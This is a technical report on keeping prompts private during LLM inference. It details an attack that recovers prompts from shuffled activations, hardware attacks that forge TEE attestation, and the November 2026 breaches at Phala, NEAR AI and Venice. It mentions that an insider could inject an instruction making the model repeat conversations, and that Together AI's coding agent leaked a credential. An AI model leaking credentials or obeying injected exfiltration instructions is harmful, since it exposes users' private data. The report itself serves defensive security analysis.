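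1. The attacker runs the model on every possible first token and records the vector that each one produces at a chosen layer.
2. It sorts the numbers in each of these vectors, and does the same with the shuffled vectors from the user's prompt. Sorting removes the effect of the shuffle, since (0.2, −0.7, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.2, −0.7) both become (−0.7, 0.2, 0.4).
3. It looks for a match. In a chat model, the first token's vector depends on no other token, so only one of the user's vectors should match, even if the vectors themselves are out of order.
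4. It keeps the token it has found, tries every possible second token after it, and continues in this way to the end of the prompt.

A vocabulary of 256,000 tokens allows 256,000⁵⁰ possible 50-token prompts, but this method needs at most 12.8 million tries. Thomas and colleagues reduced the number further by testing likely tokens first, and typically recovered a 50-token prompt in about two minutes. Rounding differs slightly between runs, so the attack accepts a close match.

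The paper tests the attack on 1,000 prompts, using shuffled vectors from Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. With both the numbers within each vector and the order of the vectors shuffled, as in PermLLM, the attack recovered at least 99.0% of the prompts perfectly from Gemma and at least 97.6% from Llama, whichever layer it used. The paper does not test the attack against working copies of the three systems, but it explains how the attack applies to each. STIP and Centaur hide the table that turns tokens into vectors, but in many models the last layer contains the same numbers, and the server has a shuffled copy of that layer.

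*CENTAUR* (2024) reports that three existing attacks recovered only meaningless text from its shuffled values. Those tests were accurate, but they could not rule out untried attacks. STIP relied on distance correlation, a statistical measure of how closely two sets of numbers are related. Thomas and colleagues show that a low value does not prevent someone from reconstructing one set from the other. PUMA's proof is stronger because it covers anything that one semi-honest server could do with its messages.

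Adding noise may help. On Gemma, a small amount of random noise combined with shuffling cut the overlap between the recovered and original text from 1.00 (identical) to 0.07 without measurably harming the model. Ten times as much noise made the model almost useless. Thomas and colleagues caution that a better attack might still recover the text despite the smaller amount of noise. Rounding the model's weights to four bits provided little protection.

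STIP has nevertheless gone into commercial use. Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *STIP*, report running it for three months on their own 70-billion-weight model, with 12% added delay and no privacy incidents. The absence of incidents is weak evidence, because a cloud provider could recover prompts from its own copies of the data without anyone noticing. The newer version adds a TEE, mainly to protect the weights. Yuan and colleagues assume that the model developer, who knows the secret shuffles, will not collude with the cloud company.

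Shuffling has also failed to hide weights in related systems where the server works on encrypted data and the user handles the nonlinear steps. In *Shuffling is Not Enough*, Kim and Lee (2026) needed 5,712 queries to extract exact information about every linear layer of a small image-recognition network, enough to identify the model and help an attacker copy it.

### Is Fission exposed to the same attack?

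*Fission* (Ugurbil, Mouris and colleagues, 2025) describes a system from the company Nillion that also reveals shuffled values. One group of servers computes matrix products on shares, shuffles the results and sends parts of them to a second group, called evaluators. The evaluators apply the nonlinear functions to the plain values, then split the results into shares and return them. On models of up to about 1.3 billion weights, Fission ran three to eight times faster than CrypTen, an older system for computing on shares.

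The general objection applies to Fission, because the evaluators see real values from the user's request and shuffling alone does not protect those values. But the published attack may not work against Fission, because the attacker needs to know which numbers belong to the same token and each evaluator sees only part of the data. Thomas and colleagues say they have not broken a shuffle that can move any number to any position in the whole table of vectors. Softmax and normalisation are harder to protect this way, because an evaluator needs related numbers together to compute them. If the evaluators combined their data, splitting it among them would no longer help.

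*Cascade*, by the researchers behind the attack (Thomas, Zahran and colleagues), proposes giving each server the vectors for only some of the tokens. If four tokens in a row are missing before the next one that a server can see, the attack has to guess five at once, which could take about 10²⁷ tries. Cascade is much faster than PUMA, but the paper claims only that it resists the attacks tested. The scheme also replaces three operators with many more (18 machines in one test), and servers that shared their vectors could fill in each other's gaps.

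### Adding trusted hardware

Running a server inside a TEE can make collusion harder, because the operator cannot simply copy the server's shares. How much harder depends on what the hardware does.

| Design | What is enough to read a prompt |
|---|---|
| Three ordinary servers | Control of any two servers |
| One server with a confidential GPU | A break in the processor's TEE, the GPU's protection or the software inside them |
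| Three servers, each in a different maker's TEE | Breaks in two makers' TEEs, or a flaw in the software that at least two servers run |
| Two servers with the trusted modules of Xue and colleagues | Both servers' shares, or a break in either module |

Using processors from different makers matters because a flaw in one company's processors could otherwise expose two servers at once. The confidential virtual machines described earlier run on Intel or AMD processors, so the third server would need another design, such as Arm's. GPUs are a bigger problem because if all three servers used NVIDIA GPUs to speed up the arithmetic, a single flaw in them could expose all of the shares.

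This arrangement would ease the conflict between speed and independence. The three servers could stand side by side, even under one administrator, because the hardware would keep them separate. But someone with physical access to the building could attack all three. The software should also have malicious security, because an attacker who broke one TEE could make that server send false numbers. The service would still have the full overhead of three-server computation, plus the smaller overhead of the TEEs.

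Xue and colleagues use hardware for a narrower task, generating the one-time keys that function secret sharing needs. Their design adds a small trusted module beside the cache of each server's GPU. The two modules verify each other and agree on a secret key, which they use to generate the one-time keys. For one BERT-Base query with malicious security, an outside dealer would have to send 37.6 gigabytes of keys and related data. The modules reduce this to less than a megabyte. These figures come from a performance model based on an earlier version of the design.

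The rest of each server, including its GPU and operating system, may be malicious. Attestation shows that a module runs the right code, but not that the GPU outside it did the right calculation. The modules therefore check tags on the GPU's results before releasing an answer. They copy or seal the data before choosing the random numbers for a check, so that the server cannot swap in different data afterwards. They also record every mask so that none is reused, because using the same mask for two secrets would reveal the difference between the secrets.

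This protects users from one malicious server, but an attacker need not defeat both the cryptography and the hardware. The servers' operators can still recover the data by combining their shares. Each module also knows the masks, so an attacker who broke into one could recover the inputs by subtracting the masks from the masked values that the servers exchange. Xue and colleagues exclude both cases from their proof, along with physical attacks on the modules, and acknowledge that their design moves trust into the modules without removing it.

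## Can the hardware and its maker's attestation be trusted?

Since September 2025, researchers have forged attestation for both Intel's and AMD's processors, on which every confidential GPU depends. Some of their attacks require someone to open the server, so the danger depends on who owns and guards the machine. Others need only the control over a server's software that a cloud provider already has.

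### A forged report for under $1,000

A processor exchanges data with its memory modules over wires called the memory bus. An interposer is a small circuit board that fits between a module and its slot and can record this traffic. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, October 2025) showed that a hobbyist could build one for DDR5, the memory in current servers, for under $1,000 using secondhand equipment, tweezers and simple soldering irons. Earlier work had put the cost at around $170,000.

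The attacker has to open the server and control its operating system. The company that owns the machine can do both, but a customer who rents a virtual machine on it can't do either.

The researchers recovered the Provisioning Certification Key from a fully updated Intel server. Intel certifies this key for each processor, which uses it to certify the keys that sign attestation reports. With this key, the researchers could sign reports for Intel TDX, or for SGX (Intel's older TEE), on machines with no protection. One forged report contained nonsensical measurements and still received Intel's highest trust status, according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an essay by an engineer at the blockchain company Ritual. The engineer puts the time needed at about 15 minutes.

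The result on AMD's hardware was narrower. Chuang and colleagues extracted signing keys from OpenSSL, a common encryption library, while it ran inside a confidential virtual machine. An attacker could use those keys to impersonate the program that owned them, but AMD's attestation reports are signed with different keys.

A client relies on the processor's report alone to know that the GPU's report comes from the right machine, so the researchers did not need to break the GPU. *C8s* (2026), a design for managing groups of confidential machines, therefore treats the processor as the trust anchor for GPU attestation. An attacker who can forge the processor's report can pair it with a genuine NVIDIA report from another computer. Both reports pass the client's checks, but the model runs on an unprotected machine whose operator can read everything.

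Chuang and colleagues did this to two applications built on Phala's dstack toolkit. One hosted programming notebooks and the other was a front end for a language model. The Hacker News reported no evidence that anyone had used the attack outside research.

### Why encrypted memory still leaks

Intel and AMD both encrypt a confidential virtual machine's memory deterministically, so the same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext. If a program stores a yes-or-no answer at one address, someone watching the memory bus sees only two ciphertexts there and can tell when the answer changes. Once they learn which ciphertext means "yes", they can read every later answer without the encryption key. An attacker who can match enough ciphertexts to known values can piece together a secret that a program processes in small parts, such as a signing key.

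Adding fresh randomness each time the processor writes to memory would prevent this, but the processor would have to store and fetch extra data for every block. Chuang and colleagues note that SGX on personal computers had stronger encryption, but it covered only 512 megabytes of memory. Intel gave up some of that protection to cover a terabyte on servers.

Server memory also lacks freshness, the assurance that data is the latest version. The processor uses a counter to protect its link to the GPU but not its main memory, so old ciphertext put back at the same address decrypts normally.

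*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) exploits this gap with an interposer that makes a memory module discard selected writes, so the processor reads old data as if it were new. On Intel TDX, the researchers switched another virtual machine into debug mode, copied its memory in plain text and restored the original settings, which left its attestation status unchanged. They also gave their own virtual machine the same measurement as a legitimate one. TDX's optional, stronger integrity mode would stop the debug-mode attack but not the measurement attack.

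The parts for DDRop cost $159, not counting development and assembly. It runs at the memory's full speed, and someone can install it in minutes during a single visit. The attacker can do everything else through software.

WireTap and Battering RAM, two attacks disclosed a few weeks before TEE.fail, work only on the older DDR4 memory (SecurityWeek, *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys*).

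| Attack | Memory | What the interposer does | What the researchers achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | DDR4 | Records traffic | Forged SGX reports |
| Battering RAM | DDR4 | Redirects memory addresses | Broke SGX's memory protection |
| TEE.fail | DDR5 | Records traffic | Forged SGX and TDX reports; took a program's keys from an AMD virtual machine |
| DDRop | DDR5 | Discards writes | Read a TDX virtual machine's memory; forged a TDX measurement |

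These interposers fit removable memory modules, so they cannot tap the memory inside the H100's sealed package, which makes the CPU's encrypted memory the easier target.

### Are physical attacks out of scope?

In its security announcement *TEE.fail* (2025), Intel repeats its position that such physical attacks are outside the scope of its protection. In *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), AMD gives the same reason for planning no mitigation.

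Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, objects that physical access is exactly what TEEs are supposed to protect against. Rob Stubbs replied in a comment on the post that a processor can hardly protect an entire system from every physical threat. Doing so would require the tamper protection found in hardware security modules, specialised devices that protect cryptographic keys. Who is right depends a good deal on where a buyer's model runs.

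Suppose a company rents confidential GPUs from Google. The Ritual engineer says Google's data centres have armed guards, biometric checks, constant surveillance and six layers of physical access control. An outsider would have little chance of fitting an interposer there, and a technician who tried would risk being noticed. For this company, the makers' exclusion of physical attacks seems reasonable, because the data centre's security makes up for the chips' lack of protection against them.

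The guards keep out intruders and deter rogue staff, but because Google employs them, they cannot protect a customer from Google's own decisions or from a court order it must obey. De Meulemeester and colleagues list access compelled by law enforcement, insiders and tampering during delivery among the ways someone could install DDRop. The Ritual engineer quotes Dionna Glaze, who worked on confidential computing at Google before moving to Apple. Glaze considers removing the host from the trust boundary a bad threat model. She thinks the technology's purpose is to make it too expensive, technically, to compel the disclosure of customers' data, but a $159 device weakens that argument too.

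Guards also help less if the client accepts a report from any genuine Intel processor. An attacker could buy a server, extract its key at home and use that key to impersonate a service that runs in Google's data centre. The attacker would still have to divert users' connections, which is hard for an outsider but much easier for someone who runs the service's network.

Google publishes the virtual firmware that its confidential machines run, and the Ritual engineer points out that anyone can run the same file at home. The client may be unable to tell the resulting TDX report from one produced in Google Cloud, because Google does not sign a statement that it possesses the processor.

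Researchers led by Muhammad Usama Sardar at TU Dresden found a related problem in attested TLS, which combines attestation with an encrypted connection. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports that an attacker could divert a connection from a legitimate server to a compromised one without the client noticing. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented this. The flaw affects Meta's private AI system for WhatsApp, among others.

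A start-up might instead rent cheaper GPUs from a host it has never met, perhaps through a network that admits anyone with a valid attestation report. The host owns the server and can work on it undisturbed for as long as it likes. The start-up should therefore expect the kind of physical attack that Intel and AMD exclude from their threat models, which costs the host less than $1,000. Attestation alone gives the start-up very little protection for prompts or weights.

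Blockchain networks that use TEEs seem to have reached the same conclusion. According to the Ritual engineer, every network that published a response to WireTap or TEE.fail either already restricted who could join or began to do so, rather than admitting anyone with a valid report.

### Attacks that use only software

A buyer in a guarded data centre should probably worry more about flaws that an administrator can exploit remotely. Intel and AMD accept responsibility for these and issue fixes.

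Two attacks from ETH Zurich target AMD servers as they start up. During start-up, a security co-processor fills in a table that records who owns each page of memory and what they may do with it. Both attacks misconfigure the connections inside the chip so that some of the co-processor's writes never reach the table. Start-up appears to succeed, but part of the protection is missing. *FABRICKED* (Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, 2026) used this to read and change a confidential virtual machine's memory and to forge attestation reports.

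*Mior* (2026) describes the later attack, which sends the writes to a device that the attacker controls. The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) reports that it worked in all 1,000 attempts. The attacker needs control of the hypervisor and the BIOS (the firmware that starts the server), plus a device such as a graphics card. AMD's threat model treats the BIOS as untrusted, so Mior is within its scope. The researchers tested one current AMD processor and consider the two previous generations potentially affected.

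AMD lists a firmware fix for Mior dated 12 August 2026 but did not plan to give server makers the full platform update until December. Customers then have to get the update from the server maker or wait for their cloud provider to install it.

Intel's TDX has had serious flaws as well. A joint review by Intel and Microsoft examined 29 possible attack vectors and confirmed six vulnerabilities. Three of them broke TDX's central guarantee by letting an attacker forge attestation data or take over the trusted firmware completely. Google carried out another review with Intel in 2025, described in *Security Assessment of Intel TDX with support for Live Migration* (Swidowski, Moghimi and colleagues, 2026). According to CRN's *Intel: Google Helped Us Find Vulnerabilities In Xeon's TDX Security Feature*, one flaw let a malicious host read the entire decrypted state of a virtual machine, even after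 the machine had passed attestation. Intel patched that flaw and four others. The reviewers also found 35 less serious problems.

More flaws followed. In August 2026, Google Cloud's *Security bulletins* (2026) announced that Google had updated its servers against TDX vulnerabilities that could let the host bypass attestation checks or decrypt protected memory. Customers generally had to do nothing, which is an advantage of a large cloud, but it also means that they rely on the host to repair the protections meant to guard against it.

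### Side channels in shared hardware

Side channels arise because programs on the same processor share many of its parts, so one program can sometimes observe the effects of another.

*SKYFALL* describes how a malicious hypervisor can recover some of the data that a confidential virtual machine leaves in an AMD processor's cache, a small, fast memory beside the computing circuits. In a test, researchers from ETH Zurich and Google obtained a disk-encryption key this way. An operator who did the same on a real service might be able to decrypt model weights stored on disk.

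PowerHooK, another attack on AMD's confidential virtual machines, recovers parts of encryption keys by repeatedly measuring the processor's power use. AMD replied that the researchers had found another way to exploit known vulnerabilities, and that on SEV-SNP the method depends on access to the processor's power-measurement interface.

A GPU shared by several customers has side channels. *PAGE404* (2026) describes how one customer can spy on another by measuring delays as data moves between GPU memory and ordinary memory. NVIDIA's feature for dividing a GPU into separate partitions did not prevent this. The attack could distinguish different language-model workloads with around 90% accuracy and estimate how many tokens a model had processed, with an average error of 4.6 tokens, but it did not recover the text. Renting the whole server removes the risk from other customers, but not from the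 operator.

### What encrypted traffic reveals

An observer on the network can learn something about a conversation without attacking the server. Encryption hides the content of a message but usually not its length. Many services send each token as soon as the model produces it, so an observer can count the tokens, estimate how many letters each contains and measure the pauses between them. The sequence of token lengths can help the observer guess the subject of an answer or recognise an answer they have seen before.

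A service can hide the size of each token by padding every message to the same length. At 64 bytes per token, a 500-token answer would take only 32 kilobytes. Sending 20 tokens at a time would conceal most of the timing. This would delay the text by about 0.16 seconds at the 123 tokens per second that Zhu and colleagues measured. The answer's total length would remain visible unless the service also padded short answers with dummy messages.

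### Which of these attacks affect three servers?

PUMA's servers keep their shares in ordinary memory, so an administrator can read them without an interposer. An attacker still needs the shares from a second server to recover the data. PUMA does not use attestation, so forged attestation does not affect it.

Side channels in a processor can also leak shares. Like other shared flaws, they matter most if two servers use the same type of processor. A flaw that let one cloud customer read another's data would be especially serious, because an outsider might collect two sets of shares without an operator's help. Timing is less of a problem than on an ordinary server, because the three servers perform the same steps whatever the prompt contains.

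Traffic analysis affects both approaches. An eavesdropper can count the tokens that pass between the client and the three servers. But the shares of every token number are the same size, so message size does not reveal a word's length.

### Dependence on the manufacturer

NVIDIA supplies the certificates, firmware, reference measurements and revocation service that Gu and colleagues traced, so a client cannot check any of them against an independent source. The client depends on Intel or AMD in much the same way for the processor.

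What a thief could do depends on which key they had.

- With one processor's attestation key, as in TEE.fail, the thief could forge reports in that processor's name until the maker revoked its certificate. The maker would first have to learn of the theft, and clients would have to check for revocation.
- With the key that certifies new chips, the thief could invent processors that do not exist. Revoking that key would also invalidate the genuine chips that depend on it.
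- With the firmware-signing key, the thief could get a chip to run firmware with a hidden way in. The altered firmware would normally fail attestation because its measurement would be wrong, but a maker acting under orders could approve the new measurement as well.

An attacker who stole a signing key could impersonate a service from then on, but could not use the key to decrypt conversations recorded earlier, because separate keys protect memory and prompts. This assumes that nobody can derive those keys from secrets the chip maker keeps.

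The Ritual engineer believes that Intel and AMD almost certainly retain root key material for their processors, and that a government could compel them to hand it over. That government could then defeat the whole system with help from the cloud provider, which can intercept the traffic. The engineer calls this speculative. As an example of legal compulsion, the essay cites US national security letters, which come with a gag order and numbered over 11,000 in 2023. Those letters mainly cover subscriber and billing records, so a demand for signing keys would probably need a different kind of order. The risk remains for anyone whose adversary is a government with authority over both companies.

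Outsiders also have trouble checking the makers' designs. Intel cooperated with the reviews of TDX, which found serious flaws, whereas Gu and colleagues had to study the H100 without its firmware's source code. Published accounts disagree even on whether Blackwell GPUs encrypt their memory. Chrapek and colleagues write that they do, while *CloakLM* (2026) describes the memory of both Hopper and Blackwell as access-controlled but unencrypted. For the B200, NVIDIA's release notes, described earlier, fit *CloakLM*'s account better.

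### Defences

Intel has indicated that it cannot change the memory encryption of existing processors with an update, so Chuang and colleagues expect attacks on the memory bus to remain possible for the foreseeable future. Programs can add randomness to sensitive data before storing it, but this is likely to add substantial overhead and would not stop DDRop, which prevents new data from reaching memory. Future processors would need both randomised encryption and a way to detect when memory returns old data.

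A client can reject a forged report if it also requires evidence that the processor is in a secure building. The simplest method is a list of approved processors, so that a key stolen from any other machine won't work. Microsoft's Azure adds its own signed certificate showing that a virtual machine runs in its cloud. Intel has specified a similar mechanism, Platform Ownership Endorsement, which any hosting company could use to vouch for its processors. When the Ritual engineer wrote, the tools for it were not available, and the engineer knew of no equivalent for AMD.

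Proof of Cloud, a project supported by several blockchain companies, sends people to verify that a given provider controls a particular processor. This could help smaller hosts, but inspecting every processor by hand does not scale well. All of these methods show who has the machine, but not that the owner has not tampered with it. They therefore help someone who trusts a known data centre, but do little for someone who does not want to have to trust its owner.

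**Several roots of trust.** Requiring signatures from both Intel and the cloud provider makes impersonation harder, because an attacker needs both companies' keys. Running the same prompt on both an Intel and an AMD machine does not help keep it secret, because a break in either machine would reveal it. The engineer notes that extra operators make a wrong answer easier to detect, since one honest operator can report a mismatch, but each operator that holds the whole secret is another place it can leak from. Using several makers improves secrecy only if the service splits the data among their machines, as in the combined design described earlier.

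**Open firmware and hardware.** Published source code and reproducible builds would let outsiders check what the measured firmware does. Publishing only the compiled file is not enough. Google does this for its virtual firmware, but nobody outside the company can confirm which source code produced it. Even with open firmware, users would still have to trust the chip. The Trustless TEE Initiative wants to develop open chips, including one that regenerates its signing key from tiny physical variations in the silicon instead of storing it. Probing such a chip would tend to destroy the key. The work on this key design alone is a four-year research programme, and a complete open TEE still needs a feasibility study.

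## How did confidential inference services fail in November 2026?

In November 2026, three confidential inference services turned out to have serious weaknesses. Phala had left a server in a mode that bypassed its protection. NEAR AI had left an administrative function inside the TEE without a password, and an intruder reached it. A researcher found that an insider at Venice could replace the key that protects users' answers. None of these weaknesses involved forging an attestation report or opening a server.

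### Two million planted secrets

Phala's problem came to light during a much wider test. Between July and November, the security company Dragos sent about two million prompts to widely used AI services. Each prompt contained a unique web link and credentials, such as keys to empty Amazon cloud accounts. Anyone who used one of these secrets must have got it from the prompt containing it. Moore (2026) reported in *Three breaches, endless leaks* that the test had uncovered break-ins at three providers, which Dragos did not name.

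The earliest break-in began in mid-July, and none of the three companies knew until Dragos told them, according to The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026). In the largest break-in, the thief took every request that Dragos sent during a few short periods in late October, with a couple of hundred keys. The provider had rejected some of those requests before a model ran, which suggests that the thief was copying traffic as it arrived. Dragos thinks the thief almost certainly copied real customers' requests as well. Someone on a single rented server also used secrets from two of the providers, so one attacker probably broke into both.

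Some of the stolen prompts had a zero-data-retention setting, which is a request that the provider not store them. An intruder can still copy such a prompt while the provider is processing it.

Other prompts leaked without a break-in. Sellers on a marketplace for cheap inference turned on logging and read customers' prompts. A Chinese AI laboratory, also unnamed, opened links from more than half of the test prompts sent to its models, including about two-thirds of those marked for no data collection or zero retention. Together AI, an American provider, had saved samples of customers' prompts for software testing. *Together AI Says Its Own Coding Agent Leaked Customer Prompts* (Faisal, 2026) reports that one of the company's AI coding agents then published a credential that gave access to the samples, and that an intruder downloaded them.

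OpenRouter passes customers' requests to many such providers through a single interface. On 22 November, OpenRouter announced in *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) that it had removed three providers and withdrawn zero-retention status from 125 endpoints, the addresses at which providers offer particular models, in some cases only as a precaution. It had found no breach of its own systems. OpenRouter is adapting Dragos's method to keep testing providers and is checking whether any forward requests to third parties.

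OpenRouter had still not named the three providers by 1 December, according to *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026). Miller (2026), in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference*, says they were apparently Atlas Cloud, GMI Cloud and Phala, based on a post on X. The evidence for Phala is fairly good. OpenRouter links to an incident report by Phala, and OpenRouter's public figures show 40 to 75 billion tokens a day going to Phala in the month up to 11 November and none afterwards. It is less clear that the three providers OpenRouter removed are the three that Dragos found had been hacked, because neither OpenRouter nor Dragos has published a list.

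### Phala's server in bypass mode

Phala sells only inference that runs in TEEs, and most of its traffic came from OpenRouter. Miller writes that the breached server was running in a developer bypass mode. Developers use such modes to test software without its full protection, and should turn them off before the software receives customers' prompts.

Miller, citing Phala's own incident report, says the attacker got in through the company's monitoring dashboard, which was outside the TEE. Operators need a dashboard to see whether their servers are working, but it does not have to handle prompts. If Phala had used the TEE properly, someone who took over the dashboard should have been like a dishonest administrator, able to control the systems around the TEE but not to read the text inside it. Miller therefore thinks the TEE would then have stopped the theft.

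The bypass was a known kind of mistake. Open-source developer Steve Phillips had previously reported that Phala's production traffic was passing through software left in such a mode.

Attestation should let a client detect a server like this and refuse to send it anything, but only if the bypass affects what the hardware measures and the client checks before sending. Phala's *Private Inference* advertises that customers' existing programs keep working once they are pointed to Phala's address, and that customers can save a receipt number when they need proof. A program with only its address changed sends prompts without checking the server, and a receipt that arrives with the answer comes too late to protect the prompt.

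Customers who came through OpenRouter had even less direct access to the attestation evidence. *OpenRouter 背後推論供應商的資料處理事件* (2026), the Chinese version of the article on OpenRouter's providers, reports Dragos's finding that prompts sent through such services often pass through several companies, each of which can read the whole prompt and response. The customer then has to trust the company that connects to the TEE to check the attestation.

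Phala had already suffered a breach in June, through the management system around its TEEs. According to Phala, parts of that system let people change confidential virtual machines without checking that they owned them. An attacker replaced the start-up scripts on other customers' machines with one that copied out their secrets. Saving the change restarted each machine and ran the new script. By the time a client's next check could detect the altered software, the secrets would already have been copied.

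### NEAR AI's unprotected administrative route

NEAR AI serves models with SGLang, an open-source program that, like vLLM, runs language models, and it runs SGLang inside the TEE. NEAR AI (2026) disclosed in an incident report of 9 November that an intruder had exploited a vulnerability in SGLang to run code on one of its servers. The intruder could have watched requests, including those in confidential mode, as the server processed them on 8 November. NEAR AI does not say whether the intruder read any.

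From that server, the intruder reached other parts of the company's systems. NEAR AI has confirmed the exposure of

- names, email addresses and some plan and balance details for about 100 users of Private Chat, a product it had already retired;
- chat history, settings and logs from 18 AI agents on an older system that did not use a TEE;
- two customers' access keys, which appeared in logs.

It found no sign that anyone had opened stored Private Chat conversations or files. The company replaced its credentials, fixed the flaw on every server and reported it to the SGLang project.

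NEAR AI attributes the breach to SGLang, but by Miller's account, NEAR AI bears more of the responsibility. SGLang has administrative routes, which are addresses for controlling the program instead of asking the model a question. One of them can run code that the sender supplies, so an operator should protect it with a password. NEAR AI never set one. The only remaining barrier was the company's own proxy, which passes outside requests to SGLang, and a flaw in the proxy let the intruder's request through.

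Orca Security had already found several vulnerabilities in SGLang earlier in 2026. Two of them let anyone who could reach certain features over a network run code without logging in.

The missing password also weakened the promise NEAR AI made at launch that the TEE prevents outside access to prompts, "including from NEAR". An employee with access to the internal network could probably have reached the unprotected route more easily than a stranger, and without needing the flaw in the proxy.

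The full extent of the exposure remains uncertain. Miller dates the attack to between 6 and 8 November, but NEAR AI mentions exposure of live requests on the 8th only. The Hacker News points out in *SGLang RCE Exploit Breaches NEAR AI, Steals Data From 18 Agents* (2026) that NEAR AI has not said whether it contacted the people whose requests passed through the server that day. The company also has not said whether the server handled chats from Leo, the Brave browser's assistant, which uses NEAR AI's TEEs for one of its models.

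Serving software can also leak data without an attacker. In October, Cloudflare's *Cross-request KV cache exposure in the GLM-5.3 Workers AI model* (2026) disclosed that a configuration mismatch had triggered an SGLang bug, which exposed stored K and V values from one request to another. A TEE would not prevent this if both requests were processed inside it, because it isolates the program from the host but relies on the program to separate its users' data.

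### The key to Venice's answers

Venice resells access to models that run in other companies' TEEs, including NEAR AI's. It offers end-to-end encryption, in which the user's device encrypts a prompt so that only the TEE can read it, and Venice passes it along. NEAR AI wrote when promoting the partnership, "Instead of trusting the system, you can verify it."

The TEE must also encrypt the answer with a key from the user. Venice uses a format designed by NEAR AI that sends this key in a header alongside the encrypted prompt. Anyone handling the message can change the header, and Venice's own server rewrites it on every request.

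A security researcher known as KTibow pointed out that this would let a Venice insider, or someone who broke into its servers, put their own key in the header. The TEE would then encrypt the answer for them instead of the user. They could read it, encrypt it again with the user's real key and pass it on, and the user would probably notice nothing. KTibow also wrote that Venice or Phala could add an instruction telling the model to repeat the conversation, which would expose the prompts too.

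Miller reports no case of anyone exploiting this design weakness, but it still undermines Venice's privacy claim, because end-to-end encryption was meant to remove the need to trust Venice. A user who checked the attestation would have found a genuine TEE running the expected software, but attestation can't show whose key arrived with a particular request.

The remedy is to tie the client's key to the encrypted prompt. The *OpenPcc* prototype described earlier does this by using that key to derive the secret that protects the prompt. If the gateway replaced the key, the virtual machine would derive a different secret and could not decrypt the prompt, so it would produce no answer for the gateway to steal.

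| | What leaked or could have leaked | What failed | What the hardware protection did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phala | Prompts sent to the breached server | Bypass mode and a monitoring dashboard | Little or nothing, because the server bypassed it |
| NEAR AI | Requests in progress on one server, plus data from systems outside the TEE | A missing password and a flaw in the proxy | Kept the host out, but the intruder was running code inside |
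| Venice | Answers, and possibly prompts | An answer key outside the encryption | Protected the computation, but could not tell whose key it had |

None of these cases involved the attacks on processors described in the previous section. This is only weak evidence about how secure the hardware is, because an attacker who finds a service with no password has no reason to build an interposer.

### Who checks the attested software?

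According to Miller, outsiders can judge whether an attested program is safe if the provider publishes the source code and the hashes of the programs built from it, and keeps a public log of attestation reports and code changes. A reproducible build ties the hashes to the source code. Without the log, a provider could run safe software during an audit and different software the next day.

Auditors then look for anything the host can change that affects what runs, or what the program can reach, without changing the attestation. Such a search might find a problem like Phala's bypass mode. Anyone could see that NEAR AI's password was missing, because the company publishes its configuration. The server would still be open even if the hardware measured that configuration perfectly and every hash matched.

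Volunteers do most of this work, and they came close to preventing the NEAR AI breach. Teemoon, which makes an Android app for the service, has reviewed every software image that NEAR AI has released since July. In August, it noted that SGLang's administrative routes required no password, and in September, that only the proxy kept outside requests from reaching them. But Teemoon later acknowledged that it had missed both the route that could run code and the flaw in the proxy.

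Four volunteer reviews after March missed Venice's flaw, although all of them covered the relevant code. Miller did one, and Juraj Bednar, who had built a program to encrypt requests to Venice, did two. Public code let outsiders look for these problems, and one eventually found Venice's, but the fact that code is public is no evidence that anyone has read it carefully enough.

Miller knows of only one professional audit of the software behind these three services, the firm zkSecurity's 2025 review of dstack, the toolkit on which NEAR AI and Phala build. SGLang's configuration and NEAR AI's proxy are separate from dstack, so even a flawless review of the toolkit could have missed the flaw that the intruder used. Miller also knows of no private inference provider that rewards outsiders for reporting flaws in this software through a bug bounty.

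The shortage does not affect every confidential AI service. Trail of Bits audited WhatsApp's system before launch, and Cure53 (2026) tested ExpressVPN's enclave-based assistant, ExpressAI, including its source code, key management and infrastructure. Such audits are valuable, but each covers only the version the auditors saw. Teemoon had dozens of NEAR AI images to review in about five months, and any of them could have introduced a new mistake. A bounty runs all year, and it might have given someone a reason to follow up on the missing password in August.

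### Would three servers have failed in the same way?

An intruder who broke into one of PUMA's servers would find only random-looking shares. The thief who copied incoming traffic in October would have collected nothing readable from a single server, and a provider that logged everything could not have found a web link or a password in its logs. Three-server software would have prevented many of the leaks that Dragos found, including those in which the provider ignored the customer's privacy settings.

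The same test also weakens the case for relying on separate companies. The honest-majority assumption is that at most one of the three servers is corrupted, but a single attacker had apparently broken into two providers at once. If those two had been running servers for the same PUMA service, the attacker could have read every prompt and copied the model.

NEAR AI's mistake could produce this result. Operators who install the same release with the same configuration file would leave the same password unset on all three servers, and an intruder would only have to repeat the attack on each one.

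A three-server service could also have a bypass mode. Developers often test three-server programs by running all three parties on one machine, and a service left in that state would give its operator every share. PUMA's users would be less likely to discover this than Phala's customers were, because PUMA has no attestation.

Three-server computation would have almost the same flaw as Venice if a reseller stood between the user and the servers. A reseller that could replace the user's key with its own in the messages to all three servers would receive enough shares of the answer to read it. To prevent this, the user's device would have to encrypt its shares separately for each server and tie its own key to each message.

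Secret sharing also does not prevent a service from mixing up users, as Cloudflare's did. The three servers run the same software and perform the same steps in the same order, so a bookkeeping error could affect all of them identically. One user's device would then receive matching shares of another user's text and combine them as usual.

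## Which approach have providers adopted for prompts, and why?

Apple, Meta, Google, Cohere and OpenAI all use TEEs to keep prompts from their own staff. The services that failed in November use the same technology but belong to much smaller companies. Most prompts still lack this protection, and their senders rely on the provider's terms of service.

### The services in December 2026

| Service | Status | AI chips | What outsiders can check |
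|---|---|---|---|
| Apple Private Cloud Compute, in Apple's data centres | In service since 2024 | Apple's own | Attestation, published software images and some source code |
| Apple Private Cloud Compute, on Google Cloud | Staged rollout, announced in June 2026 | NVIDIA Blackwell | Apple promises the same as in its own data centres |
| Meta Private Processing | In service since 2025 | NVIDIA | Attestation and outside audits |
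| Google Private AI Compute | In service since 2025 | Google's own (TPUs) | Attestation and the summary of an outside audit, but no code or software images |
| Cohere Model Vault, encrypted tier | In service since September 2026 | NVIDIA | Attestation; Cohere plans to publish its serving software |
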